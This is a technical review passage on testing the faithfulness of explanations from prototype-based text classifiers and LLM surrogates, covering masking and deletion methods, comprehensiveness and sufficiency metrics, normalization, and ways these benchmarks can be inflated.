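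An earlier version of the work, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, also gives full results for a fourth LLM, Mistral-7B. The IMDB movie reviews and the hotel reviews are either positive or negative. DBPedia contains Wikipedia texts about people, animals, buildings and natural places, and the consumer complaints concern four kinds of financial product. The next table shows how often, in percent, the surrogate gave the same label as the LLM.

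| LLM | IMDB | Hotels | DBPedia | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5 | 98.4 | 91.0 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 | 90.7 | 70.2 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 98.6 | 94.7 | 87.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7 | 98.7 | 87.0 | 84.4 |

The average over all 16 combinations is 89.6 percent. Comprehensiveness varies much more, as the following table shows. The best rival's score is in parentheses.

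| LLM | IMDB | Hotels | DBPedia | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.156 (0.118) | 0.141 (0.088) | 0.191 (0.188) | 0.268 (0.241) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 (−0.005) | 0.109 (0.083) | 0.212 (0.161) | 0.104 (0.048) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.172 (0.121) | 0.146 (0.108) | 0.283 (0.237) | 0.317 (0.273) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.365 (0.162) | 0.343 (0.148) | 0.389 (0.250) | 0.351 (0.308) |

ProtoSurE leads in all 16 cells, by about 0.04 on average for the first three LLMs and by 0.15 for Mistral-7B. The size of one lead depends on the version of the paper. For Llama-3.1-8B on DBPedia, Wei and colleagues reported 0.271 in 2025 and 0.191 in 2026, while the best rival stayed at 0.188, so the lead shrank from 0.083 to 0.003.

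The printed formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency subtract the average fall from 1, but the reported scores make sense only without that subtraction.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the rival methods. The researchers scored each sentence by averaging the scores of its tokens, so one decisive word counts for less in a sentence of 30 words than in a sentence of five. They also tried the sum and the maximum, but judged that the average gave the most reasonable results.

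In one respect, though, this is a better test than Fanconi and colleagues' test on movie reviews. ProtoSurE chooses its sentences without testing deletions on the LLM, so deleting them is a separate check. A method that ranked sentences by how much confidence fell when each was removed would get a perfect deletion correlation by construction.

Wei and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini on hotel reviews and again report that ProtoSurE scored best on every metric. But its comprehensiveness was only 0.005, meaning that removing the sentences it ranked highest lowered confidence by half a percentage point on average. Explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote about its own answers scored 0.004. ProtoSurE's deletion correlation was −0.239, so the sentences it ranked as more important tended to matter less. Yet removing the top sentence changed 19.7 percent of the labels. Each of those changes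 must have lowered the probability of the original label, so confidence must have risen after other deletions to keep the average near zero.

#### Why the surrogate's prototypes can't drive the LLM

Proto-Trex uses prototypes to calculate the label, whereas in ProtoSurE the LLM produces its label without the surrogate. Deleting every prototype from the surrogate wouldn't change the LLM's label or confidence. The prototypes therefore can't have caused the LLM's output, even if they describe it well.

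The deletion scores test only which sentences the surrogate ranks highest. In the hotel example, if the prototype about cleanliness were swapped for one about quiet rooms and the order of the three sentences stayed the same, the explanation would give the wrong reason, but all six deletion scores would be unchanged.

An agreement of 89.6 percent means the surrogate gives a different label from the LLM for about one text in ten. For those texts, it explains a label that the LLM did not give. For Llama-3.2-3B on DBPedia, the two disagree on three texts in ten. Wei and colleagues warned in the 2025 version that the explanations are only as faithful as the surrogate's imitation of the LLM.

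Two classifiers can assign the same labels for different reasons. If two unrelated classifiers are each right on 95 percent of reviews in a two-class task, they must agree on at least 90 percent of them. The surrogate matched 96.5 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's labels after training on 128 hotel reviews, and 98.4 percent after training on 1,024. The match at 128 is probably high because it is easy to tell whether a hotel review is positive, not because so few labels taught the surrogate how the LLM works. Training the same surrogate on the correct labels instead of the LLM's would show how much of the agreement comes from imitation.

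The extra word weights come from the LLM's own calculations, so they could help link the surrogate to the LLM, but leaving them out lowered average agreement by less than one percentage point for each LLM. The weights also add up to 1 within each sentence, so they measure the relative importance of words in a sentence but not which sentence matters most.

### Masking one label's words

The main text of *ProtoSiTex* reports no test that removes words or sentences, although a supplement lists a fidelity measure. The experiments in the main text change the encoder, the similarity measure or the training procedure and then measure how well the model classifies. A masking test would help check the paper's claim that its explanations are faithful, because they leave out part of the model's calculation.

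The model splits a text at punctuation marks such as commas and semicolons, links each piece to its closest prototype, and uses the labels predicted for those prototypes. A reader can follow this path from a phrase to a label, but an attention layer combines information from every piece before the model predicts a prototype's labels. A phrase about the staff could therefore raise the score for "Food" without the explanation linking the two, and only removing the phrase would reveal this effect.

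The paper's new dataset is well suited to such a test. It contains 3,002 hotel reviews, each with up to eight labels for aspects such as food, price and location, and trained annotators marked the phrase responsible for every label. An experimenter could mask the phrase marked for "Food" and check whether that label disappears while the others stay. The other labels would serve as a control, because they would also be affected if shortening the review made the classifier less confident in general.

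Masking could also test explanations of individual errors. The model labels the tweet "i love ur angry comments" as anger, when the correct label is joy, and *ProtoSiTex* attributes the mistake to the word "angry". This explanation is reasonable, and masking "angry" would test it. If the label changed to joy, the explanation would probably be right, but if it didn't change, something else in the tweet would have to explain the error.

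## Masking or replacing the words of the prototype sentence

Masking words of the input tests only part of the explanation, because people also draw conclusions from the words of the prototype sentence. If a classifier explains a positive label with "a real winner – smart, funny, subtle, and resonant", a reader may assume that "funny" is what the sentence and the review have in common. An experimenter can check this by masking or replacing "funny" in the prototype sentence.

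### When a changed sentence can change the prediction

Masking or replacing words of the prototype sentence can change the prediction only if the prototype vector is the encoding of that sentence. The review "Warm and funny, though the ending drags" had a similarity of 0.80 to this prototype, whose class weight is 3.0, and a 0.90 probability of being positive. The table shows what could happen when an experimenter masks one word of the prototype sentence, using invented similarities for the masked versions.

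| Prototype sentence | Similarity of its encoding to the review | Similarity × class weight | p(positive) with projection | p(positive) without projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "subtle" masked | 0.77 | 2.31 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| "funny" masked | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

With projection, masking "funny" lowers the contribution by 0.90 and masking "subtle" lowers it by only 0.09, so "funny" does far more to link the two texts. Without projection, the probability stays at 0.90 whichever word is masked. It would stay the same even if the experimenter replaced the whole sentence with unrelated text, so the lack of change doesn't show that "funny" is unimportant.

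An experimenter can replace the prototype vector with the encoding of the masked sentence, but that makes two changes at once. Suppose the review has a similarity of 0.80 to the vector, 0.72 to the encoding of the full sentence, and 0.50 to the encoding with "funny" masked. The similarity falls by 0.30 in total, but 0.08 of that comes from replacing the vector with the encoding of the full sentence. Only the remaining 0.22 comes from masking "funny", so the effect of masking is best measured from the encoding of the full sentence.

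Even a projected prototype stops matching its sentence if the encoder is trained further after projection, because the sentence's encoding changes. A simple check is to encode the unchanged sentence first and confirm that the result equals the prototype.

### The distance between a prototype and its sentence

Koulogeorge and colleagues measured how far each prototype in proto-lm and ProtoTEx lies from the encoding of its sentence, a distance they call the faithfulness gap. The distance was above zero for every prototype in models trained on five-class movie reviews and on cancer abstracts.

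This is unsurprising, since neither model ever sets the prototype equal to its sentence's encoding. The size of the gap between them matters more, but it is hard to judge on its own. By the triangle inequality, an input's distances to the prototype and to the sentence's encoding can differ by at most the gap. If the gap in proto-lm were 0.5 and similarity were 1 divided by distance, an input at a distance of 4 from the prototype would have a similarity of 0.25 to it and between 0.22 and 0.29 to the sentence. An input at a distance of 1 would have a similarity of 1 to the prototype, but its similarity to the sentence could be anywhere from 0.67 to 2. The gap therefore matters most for the inputs closest to a prototype, which are the ones whose explanations show its sentence.

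Xie and colleagues had measured the same distance two years earlier, but they treated it as a sign of quality. On two datasets, proto-lm's prototypes lay much closer to their sentences than prototypes trained with the loss function of an earlier image classifier, and about as close as ProtoTEx's. Neither comparison shows whether the distance is small enough for the sentence to stand in for the vector.

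They also gave a theoretical argument that treats each prototype as a probability distribution over all training texts, with each text's probability inversely proportional to its distance from the prototype. The nearest text is then the most probable, but its probability can be tiny. If one text among 10,000 is ten times closer than the others, which are all equally far away, its probability is about 0.1 percent. That probability approaches 100 percent only as the text's distance shrinks to zero, and projection makes that distance exactly zero.

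Koulogeorge and colleagues, who include all three designers of proto-lm, write that the removal scores of 2023 gave "a false sense of the model's faithfulness", but they don't offer a better score. They argue in an appendix that no existing measure of faithfulness applies to whole examples, and they base their case on the principle that an explanation has to take part in the calculation. But an experimenter could get a score fairly simply by replacing every vector with the encoding of its sentence, changing nothing else, and counting how many test texts get a different label. The sentences would be good substitutes for the vectors if 1 percent of the labels changed, but not if 20 percent did.

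### What projection does to accuracy

To close the gap, Koulogeorge and colleagues project the prototypes after training, which they call Faithful Projection. In proto-lm, each prototype must move to a text of its own class. They tested projection together with Faithful Retrieval, their rules for ranking prototypes and avoiding negative class weights. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points for three models built on several language models.

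| Model | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| proto-lm | +0.72 | +9.7 (BERT, cancer abstracts) | −5.5 (RoBERTa, five-class movie reviews) |
| ProtoTEx | −2.94 | +2.3 (RoBERTa, five-class movie reviews) | −14.5 (BART, sentence pairs) |
| ProtoPatient | +0.64 | +4.3 (BART, sentence pairs) | −4.1 (BART, five-class movie reviews) |

The averages are as printed. The individual results give −3.1 for ProtoTEx and +0.7 for ProtoPatient.

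Koulogeorge and colleagues are too generous to the ProtoTEx results when they conclude that their remedy doesn't compromise performance. On the two tasks with sentence pairs, ProtoTEx lost 9.5 points on average when built on BERT, RoBERTa or BART. With BERT, its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 66.7 to 53.0 percent, little better than guessing between two labels. It lost almost nothing on these tasks when built on the newer ELECTRA and Llama 2. The number of prototypes can't explain the difference on the task where BERT did so badly, because all five versions used 200.

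The gain for proto-lm is also less reliable than it appears, because more than half of it comes from one of 23 results, a rise from 84.3 to 94.0 percent on the cancer abstracts.

Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect that projection hurts ProtoTEx because a prototype that has learned to support one class may be closest to a training text from another class. Projection then moves the prototype onto that text, but its class weights still favor the original class.

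Only the ProtoPatient result isolates the effect of projection. This model, designed to predict diagnoses from clinical text, has one prototype per class and no class weights, so Faithful Retrieval has nothing to constrain. Its accuracy barely changed on average. However, Koulogeorge and colleagues found a smaller gap in ProtoPatient than in the other two models, so projection moved its prototypes less.

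Projection lowered balanced accuracy much more in Proto-Trex. The next table gives the scores that Friedrich and colleagues report for an ordinary classifier, for Proto-Trex before projection, and for Proto-Trex after projection and retraining of the final layer.

| Encoder and texts | No prototypes (%) | Prototypes, not projected (%) | Prototypes, projected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, Yelp reviews | 94.92 | 94.13 | 93.59 |
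| SBERT, movie reviews | 84.56 | 83.23 | 80.05 |
| SBERT, toxic comments | 84.40 | 83.11 | 73.19 |
| CLIP, Yelp reviews | 93.78 | 93.41 | 87.16 |
| CLIP, movie reviews | 75.49 | 73.26 | 63.52 |
| CLIP, toxic comments | 80.82 | 80.74 | 67.75 |

Adding a prototype layer lowered performance by 1.0 point on average, and projecting the prototypes so that each vector matches a real sentence lowered it by another 7.1. A poorly placed prototype probably does more damage in Proto-Trex, which has only ten, than in the proto-lm models in the 2025 comparison, which had between 200 and 1,100. With hundreds of prototypes, the errors may partly cancel out.

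In a large set of prototypes, those that the model projects onto the same sentence become exact copies of each other. They act as one prototype with their class weights added together. An experimenter who masks a word in that sentence must therefore update every copy, or the unchanged copies will hide part of the effect.

This loss of variety may explain another result from Koulogeorge and colleagues, who applied their remedy to 24 proto-lm models while limiting the number of training texts available for projection. Accuracy generally dropped significantly when many prototypes shared a small pool of texts, but it rose when there were few prototypes and few texts. Koulogeorge and colleagues think projection helped those few prototypes capture the most important features, but the gain could also have come from removing the negative weights.

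### Shortened and replaced sentences in Proto-Trex

Friedrich and colleagues changed prototype sentences to make explanations easier to read, not to test them, but they reported enough numbers for a small test.

They shortened a prototype by cutting everything beyond two sentences or 15 tokens, as long as the cosine similarity between the old and new encodings stayed above a threshold, initially 0.8. In the restaurant model they shortened eight of the ten prototypes and left the other two unchanged because cutting them would have changed their sentiment too much. Accuracy on Yelp reviews stayed at 93.64 percent.

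A cosine similarity threshold of 0.8 is loose because it allows shortening to turn the sentence's vector by up to 37 degrees. If a review has a similarity of 0.90 to the original sentence, its similarity to the shortened one could be anywhere from 0.46 to 1. Checking whether shortening preserved a particular match therefore requires measuring the review's similarity to the shortened sentence directly.

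One review praises a restaurant's good food and kind service. A prototype sentence matched to it calls the place inviting, says that the food is great and ends by calling the service phenomenal. A reader would probably have named the praise for the service as one reason for the match, but cutting it raised the sentence's similarity to the review slightly, from 0.90 to 0.92. Removing another sentence's description of a prompt and attentive employee lowered its similarity from 0.79 to 0.76. These are only two sentences and one review, but they show how easily a reader can misjudge which words matter to the match.

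The final contributions can't be used for this comparison. They rose by 0.84 and 0.70, almost entirely because retraining had raised the class weights.

The same problem occurs when people replace a sentence. Friedrich and colleagues show explanations for a lukewarm review of a restaurant's staff. The original top prototype begins "They literally treat you like you are bothering them", and in the revised model "They offer a bad service" appears to replace it.

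| Prototype sentence | Similarity | Class weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They literally treat you like you are bothering them" | 0.58 | 6.95 | 4.01 |
| "They offer a bad service" | 0.50 | 3.25 | 1.63 |

With the old class weight, the new sentence would still have contributed about 3.5. Most of the drop to 1.63 therefore came from retraining, which also raised the weights of two complaints whose sentences and similarities had not changed.

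In a separate trial on Yelp reviews, Friedrich and colleagues replaced the "Horrible customer service" prototype with "They offer a bad service", retrained the final layer and got an accuracy of 93.78 percent. The model reached 93.61 percent with the prototype removed altogether, so this result doesn't show that the new sentence works as well as the old one. To test the wording, the experimenter has to keep the old weights, because retraining can always give a useless replacement a weight near zero. Even with a sentence about parking as the replacement, the retrained model should reach about 93.61 percent.

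The GPT-2 version of Proto-Trex, where the sentences only approximate the prototypes, would be harder to test. Each GPT-2 prototype represents a group of four tokens, which the program highlights within a longer text. GPT-2 encodes tokens in context, so the encoding of those four can depend on words outside the group. An experimenter would first have to replace each prototype vector with the encoding of its highlighted group and delete each review's top prototype again. If accuracy still fell by about 35 points, the earlier result would apply to the displayed text as well as the vectors. The experimenter would then mask words outside the group and check whether the group's encoding changes.

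### Testing the highlighted words of a prototype

Fanconi and colleagues use the same search to highlight words in the input and in the prototype sentence. For the prototype sentence, they remove words from it and measure its similarity to the input. The words highlighted in a given prototype can differ from one input to the next. In their examples, they use the sentence that begins "Plodding, poorly written, murky and weakly acted" to explain the labels of two reviews, one that calls a film "insufferable" and another that complains about a clumsy last scene. The highlights are meant to show which part of the sentence matches each review.

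The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores for this model cover only words of the input, so Fanconi and colleagues did not test the prototype highlights. Their model is well suited to such a test because its encoder is frozen and its finished prototypes are exact encodings of their sentences. The missing test could work as follows:

1. Encode every prototype sentence again and confirm that it matches its vector.
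2. For each test review, find the prototype with the largest contribution and the words highlighted in its sentence.
3. Mask those words, encode the sentence and put the result in place of the prototype. Leave the class weights and all other prototypes unchanged.
4. Record the similarity, the gap between the logits and the label.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same number of random words from the same sentence.
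6. Repeat them again while keeping only the highlighted words.

As with masked input words, masking the highlighted words in step 5 would need to lower the similarity more than masking random words, but that result alone would be weak evidence because the search already picks words whose removal lowers the similarity. Step 5 can also show how large the difference is. If masking three highlighted words lowered the similarity from 0.80 to 0.75 and masking three random words lowered it to 0.77, the highlights would explain little of the match.

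Step 6 is a stronger test because the search never encodes the highlighted words on their own. If those words alone keep most of the similarity, they probably account for the match.

Another useful control is to mask the words highlighted for a *different* review. The next table, again with invented similarities, shows a result that would support the highlights.

| Word masked in the prototype sentence | Similarity to "Warm and funny, though the ending drags" | Similarity to "A clever, well-plotted thriller" |
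|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| "funny" | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| "smart" | 0.76 | 0.49 |

Here "funny" links the sentence to one review and "smart" links it to the other, as the highlights would indicate. If masking "funny" had lowered both similarities to about 0.50, the word would matter to the sentence's encoding in general, and highlighting it would give no information specific to either review.

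Replacing a word with a synonym can show whether a match depends on the word's meaning or on the word itself, which masking can't. If the experimenter changes "funny" to "witty" and the similarity stays near 0.80, the match depends on the meaning. If the similarity drops as far as it does when "funny" is masked, the encoder may have matched the same word in both texts.

Predicted labels are a poor measure for this test because other prototypes can keep a label from changing. As long as the similarity doesn't become negative, masking words in a prototype sentence can't lower the logit by more than deleting the prototype would. When Fanconi and colleagues deleted the top prototype for each review, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, so masking a few of its words would probably change accuracy even less. Masking the highlighted words in the top three prototypes at once could have a larger effect.

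The test would also take less computation than masking the input. The encodings of the test reviews stay the same, so the experimenter only has to encode the altered prototype sentences. With 20 prototype sentences of 15 words each, removing one word at a time produces 300 new sentences. Once these are encoded, the experimenter can calculate their similarity to any number of reviews without running the encoder again. Finding highlights for a particular review takes more runs, because after the first word the search depends on the review. But the 300 encodings are enough to check whether different reviews depend on different words of the same prototype sentence.

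## How masking and scoring choices distort the results

When an experimenter cuts "funny" out of "Warm and funny, though the ending drags", the encoder receives "Warm and, though the ending drags". The input now contains less praise, but it is also a broken sentence unlike those in the training data. Either change can lower the classifier's confidence, and the comprehensiveness score can't separate the two effects.

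Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be on photographs. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image with a constant value, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New classifiers trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53 percent, so most of the information was still there, and most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy came from unfamiliar input. The effect may be smaller on text, because neighboring words are less redundant than neighboring pixels.

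Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a model's response to unfamiliar text may have little to do with anything it learned. They accept that, for a given trained model, replacing the words certainly caused the drop in confidence. They imagine a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in that training, so the output depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights. By the same reasoning, two copies of a classifier trained from different starting weights could agree on every intact review and still get different comprehensiveness scores.

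In a prototype classifier, the similarities can help detect this problem. An encoder may place a broken sentence far from all normal text, and therefore far from every prototype. If masking "funny" lowers the review's similarity to positive and negative prototypes by about the same amount, the mask has probably just made the sentence odd.

### Deleting, masking or substituting words

Hase and colleagues compared five methods of removing tokens from text. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on movie reviews and on pairs of sentences. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens with each method, so they attribute any difference in accuracy to the method.

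| Operation | What it does | Accuracy on the incomplete texts |
|---|---|---|
| attention mask | stops the model from attending to the word | among the best two |
| mask token | puts a placeholder where the word was | among the best two |
| deletion | closes the gap and shortens the text | up to 4.7 points below the attention mask |
| zero vector | replaces the word's vector with zeros | up to 10.5 points below the mask token |
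| substitution | averages the prediction over words proposed by a language model | often more than 10 points below the best |

The last row is surprising because substitution produces the most natural sentences. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar a text is, since replacing words can also change what the text means. In the example, a language model might fill the gap with "slow", which adds a complaint and would exaggerate the importance of "funny". It might also choose "charming", which restores the praise and would hide that importance. With 80 percent of the words replaced, the whole review may mean something else.

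Fanconi and colleagues delete words in their search. Repeating the search with an attention mask would show whether it still picks the same words. Choosing how to remove words is harder in Proto-Trex, because GPT-2 has no mask token. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2's end-of-sequence token instead. Doing the same in Proto-Trex would mean comparing its SBERT and GPT-2 versions under different operations, whereas an attention mask works in both.

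### Training on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues recommend also training the classifier on incomplete texts. For every training text, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5 to 50 percent of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the operations.

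Training models on incomplete texts also lowered many explanation scores. On a set of yes/no questions, Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the best-scoring ones. The comprehensiveness of these explanations was 55.78 points for normally trained models and 31.62 for models trained on incomplete texts. Because the models differ, the gap may not be entirely an artifact of masking. Still, a score that can fall by two fifths when the training changes is hard to interpret on its own.

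In a prototype classifier, this remedy could also change the prototypes. They would move towards the incomplete copies, and projection might then turn a fragment into a prototype sentence, so the designer would have to restrict projection to complete texts. With a frozen encoder like that of Fanconi and colleagues, training could adjust only the later layers, and the encoder would react to broken sentences exactly as before.

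Hooker and colleagues go further with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). This method removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains new models from scratch and measures how far accuracy falls. The simple explanation methods they tested did no better than a random ranking.

ROAR measures whether the remaining data still contain enough information, not which information the original model used. An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues' paper shows the difference. All 16 features share a large noise term, but only four carry any signal. A linear model can use the other 12 to subtract the noise from those four. When they removed the 12 first, the original linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none. Hooker and colleagues treat the original model's loss of accuracy as misleading, but it correctly showed that the model depended on those 12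 features.

Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. In text, a method that mostly removes adjectives from positive reviews and verbs from negative ones would leave gaps that reveal the label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR related to blurriness, which has no obvious counterpart in text.

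If an experimenter masked the highlighted words in every review and retrained a prototype classifier, the classifier would learn new prototypes, and readers would see different sentences. Friedrich and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both removed prototypes instead of words and then retrained later layers, which let the remaining prototypes compensate.

### Does zeroing a prototype cause the same problem?

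Zeroing a prototype leaves the encoder's input intact, and a linear final layer responds predictably even to unfamiliar input. However, a similarity of zero may be unrealistic. In the earlier example with prototypes A to D, B had a class weight of 5 and a similarity of 0.8 to the review. Suppose B's similarity to the training texts always lies between 0.6 and 0.9, with an average of 0.7. B then adds at least 3.0 to the positive logit of every training text, even the most negative, and training will have set the other weights to balance that.

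| Similarity to B | Positive logit | Negative logit | p(positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as measured | 5.8 | 3.9 | 0.870 |
| 0.7, the average | 5.3 | 3.9 | 0.802 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 0.109 |

Setting the similarity to zero shows how much of the logit comes from B, while setting it to the average shows how much this review gained by being closer to B than a typical text is. The latter is nearer to what a reader understands by "this review resembles B". If similarity to B hardly varied between reviews, B would work like a constant bias, and zeroing the similarity could flip many labels even though B did almost nothing to tell reviews apart.

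Nonlinear layers after the prototypes bring back the original problem. For instance, the LSTM in ProtoryNet might respond unpredictably to a sentence with no matching prototype. Letting the sentence match its next-nearest prototype avoids this.

### How often a metric picks the better explanation

Even with a good masking operation, the experimenter has to choose a scoring metric. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared six in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They used BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN), trained on two sets of movie reviews and one of news articles. For each model and dataset, they made 8,000 pairs of explanations. One explanation in each pair came from an established method such as LIME, and the other gave every word a random importance. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it gives the established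 method the better score.

| Metric | BERT (%) | CNN (%) | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| correlation as words are added | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| correlation as words are removed | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| share of words removed before the label flips | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| whether removing the top word flips the label | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

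Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest averages and need few runs. The metric in the last row has only two possible values, most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure, so its result doesn't mean that it is worse than guessing. Wei and colleagues scored ProtoSurE with sentence versions of these six metrics, so its leads on comprehensiveness and sufficiency deserve more weight than its leads on label flips.

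Guessing would give about 50 percent on a metric without ties, so 76.7 percent is only a little more than halfway from guessing to perfect. For about one text in four, LIME or a similar method scored no higher than random numbers on comprehensiveness. Averaging over thousands of texts reduces random errors of this kind, but not a bias that affects every text, such as the bias caused by broken sentences.

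The study also assumes that the established methods are more faithful than random scores. If one of them worked badly on some model, a metric that detected this would get a lower score. Chan and colleagues suggest using transparent models, whose true explanations are known. Using the final layer of a prototype classifier for this would make the test too easy, because comprehensiveness on a positive logit can never be higher for a random ranking than for a ranking by contribution. The same test on a ranking by similarity would be more informative, especially if the comparison were with random prototypes of the predicted class.

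### Masking words in proportion to their importance

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose soft masking, which sets a random part of each word's vector to zero based on the word's importance. The usual scoring removes "funny" and "written" equally, even if one matters four times as much. When soft masking is used to measure comprehensiveness, a word with an importance of 0.8 loses about 80 percent of the numbers in its vector, and a word with 0.2 loses about 20 percent. For sufficiency, the words keep about those percentages instead.

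Across four datasets and five explanation methods, soft masking raised the diagnosticity of comprehensiveness from 0.394 to 0.529 and that of sufficiency from 0.349 to 0.462. However, soft comprehensiveness did slightly worse than the usual version on reading comprehension, and soft sufficiency did worse on news articles.

The low starting values are puzzling. For comprehensiveness with BERT on short movie reviews, Zhao and Aletras report 0.409, while Chan and colleagues report 75.4 percent. The two studies used different explanation methods, but the formulas may also matter. Zhao and Aletras count any rise in confidence as no change, so two explanations that both raise confidence would tie, and ties count as failures. Some of the benefit of soft masking may therefore come from fewer ties.

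Soft masking can also produce unfamiliar input, because partly erased word vectors are unusual too. Erasing whole vectors was among the weaker operations that Hase and colleagues tested. Soft masking is still used for large language models. *Noiser* (2025), which measures how much each input word influences such a model, uses the sum of the two soft scores as its final measure of faithfulness.

Soft masking the words that Fanconi and colleagues find would take account of each word's share of the fall in similarity. But it would add nothing to a prototype test scored on logits, because halving a prototype's contribution lowers the logit by exactly half as much as deleting it.

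### Equal scores that mean different things

Edin and colleagues show that a model's confidence and the way it combines its inputs both limit its comprehensiveness score. On one dataset, the largest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They list eleven studies that compare such scores across models, and warn that those studies' conclusions may be misleading.

They propose to measure each score against the limits for that model and text:

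normalized score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

In an invented example, two classifiers both give the review "Warm, funny, short" a probability of 0.90 for "positive", and the explanation ranks the words in that order for both. The experimenter removes the words one after another and averages the drops in probability. For simplicity, the effects of the words add up.

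| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall without "warm" | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Fall without "warm" and "funny" | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Fall without all three | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| **Average fall** | **0.43** | **0.43** |
| Highest average with any order | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Lowest average with any order | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| **Normalized score** | **0.75** | **0.42** |

The explanation gets the same raw score for both models, but it fits Model 1 much better. For Model 1, it only swaps the order of two words of similar importance, while for Model 2, the word it ranks first has no effect.

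Finding the exact limits means trying every order in which the words can be removed, and even ten words have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Edin and colleagues therefore also offer an approximate search that extends only the most promising orders. Using this search on the comparison by Fanconi and colleagues would show how close the prototype model and the rationale network each came to its own maximum. Wei and colleagues need normalization less, because they compared explanation methods on the same LLM. Normalization can't change which of two methods scores higher on a single text, but it could change which has the higher average, because texts whose limits are far apart count for more in a raw average.

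Prototype deletion has the same problem even when the explanation is exact. Edin and colleagues give two linear models that could also be the final layers of two prototype classifiers. Four inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to an output of 1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing the inputs cumulatively in the correct order, from largest contribution to smallest, lowers the output by an average of 0.75 in the first model and 0.90 in the second. The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs.

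Xie and colleagues already divide by the full logit in their scores for proto-lm, but this doesn't remove the effect of how contributions are spread across prototypes. The highest and lowest possible scores would be easy to add, since sorting the contributions gives them without a search. In the example with prototypes A to D, deleting A, the most similar prototype, gave a Comp of 0.31. Deleting a single prototype can give at most 0.69 and at least 0, so the normalized score is 0.45. If all prototypes contribute equally, every order gives the same score and the formula divides zero by zero, so the normalized score is undefined.

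### Optimizing for the score

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised comprehensiveness scores without improving any explanation. They trained a detector to recognize whether a text was complete, contained only the explanation, or lacked it. The program sent complete texts to the original classifier, but gave the original label a probability of zero when the detector found the explanation missing.

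On ERASER's movie reviews, this trick raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's performance on complete reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME had scored without the trick. Nobody would build such a detector by accident, but Hase and colleagues' results show that even a change in training made in good faith can shift the score a great deal, because the score depends on how the model treats incomplete text.

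*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) openly optimizes for faithfulness scores. Guo and colleagues train a network to produce importance scores by imitating explanations from existing methods, after filtering out explanations that do badly on any of ten faithfulness metrics. The network also learns to make the summed importance of a set of words match the effect of removing that set. They then evaluate the network on the same ten metrics, where it has the best average rank in all 12 tasks, tying with simple occlusion on both news tasks. None of the ten metrics is called comprehensiveness, but one likewise averages the change in the output as the most important parts are removed.

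The classifier stays the same and the network has to predict its real responses, so this isn't a trick like the detector. But the result is weak evidence of faithfulness beyond those metrics. Guo and colleagues argue that the ideal solution to their training problem provides a theoretical "ground truth", but their proof assumes that one set of importance scores can fit every possible removal.

Some models have no such scores. Suppose a classifier loses 0.7 of its confidence only if both "superb" and "gripping" are missing, and 0.3 only if both "fresh" and "clever" are missing. Removing "superb" and "gripping" lowers confidence more than removing "superb" and "fresh", so "gripping" must score higher than "fresh". But removing "fresh" and "clever" lowers confidence more than removing "gripping" and "clever", so "fresh" must score higher than "gripping". Reviews often repeat their praise, so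 this kind of redundancy is probably common.

Prototypes in a linear final layer don't interact like this, so an extra network would have nothing to learn. A designer could still raise Comp by penalizing models that spread a logit over many prototypes. Unlike Hsia and colleagues' detector, this penalty would change what the predictions are based on, and the five prototypes that a reader sees would contribute more of the logit.
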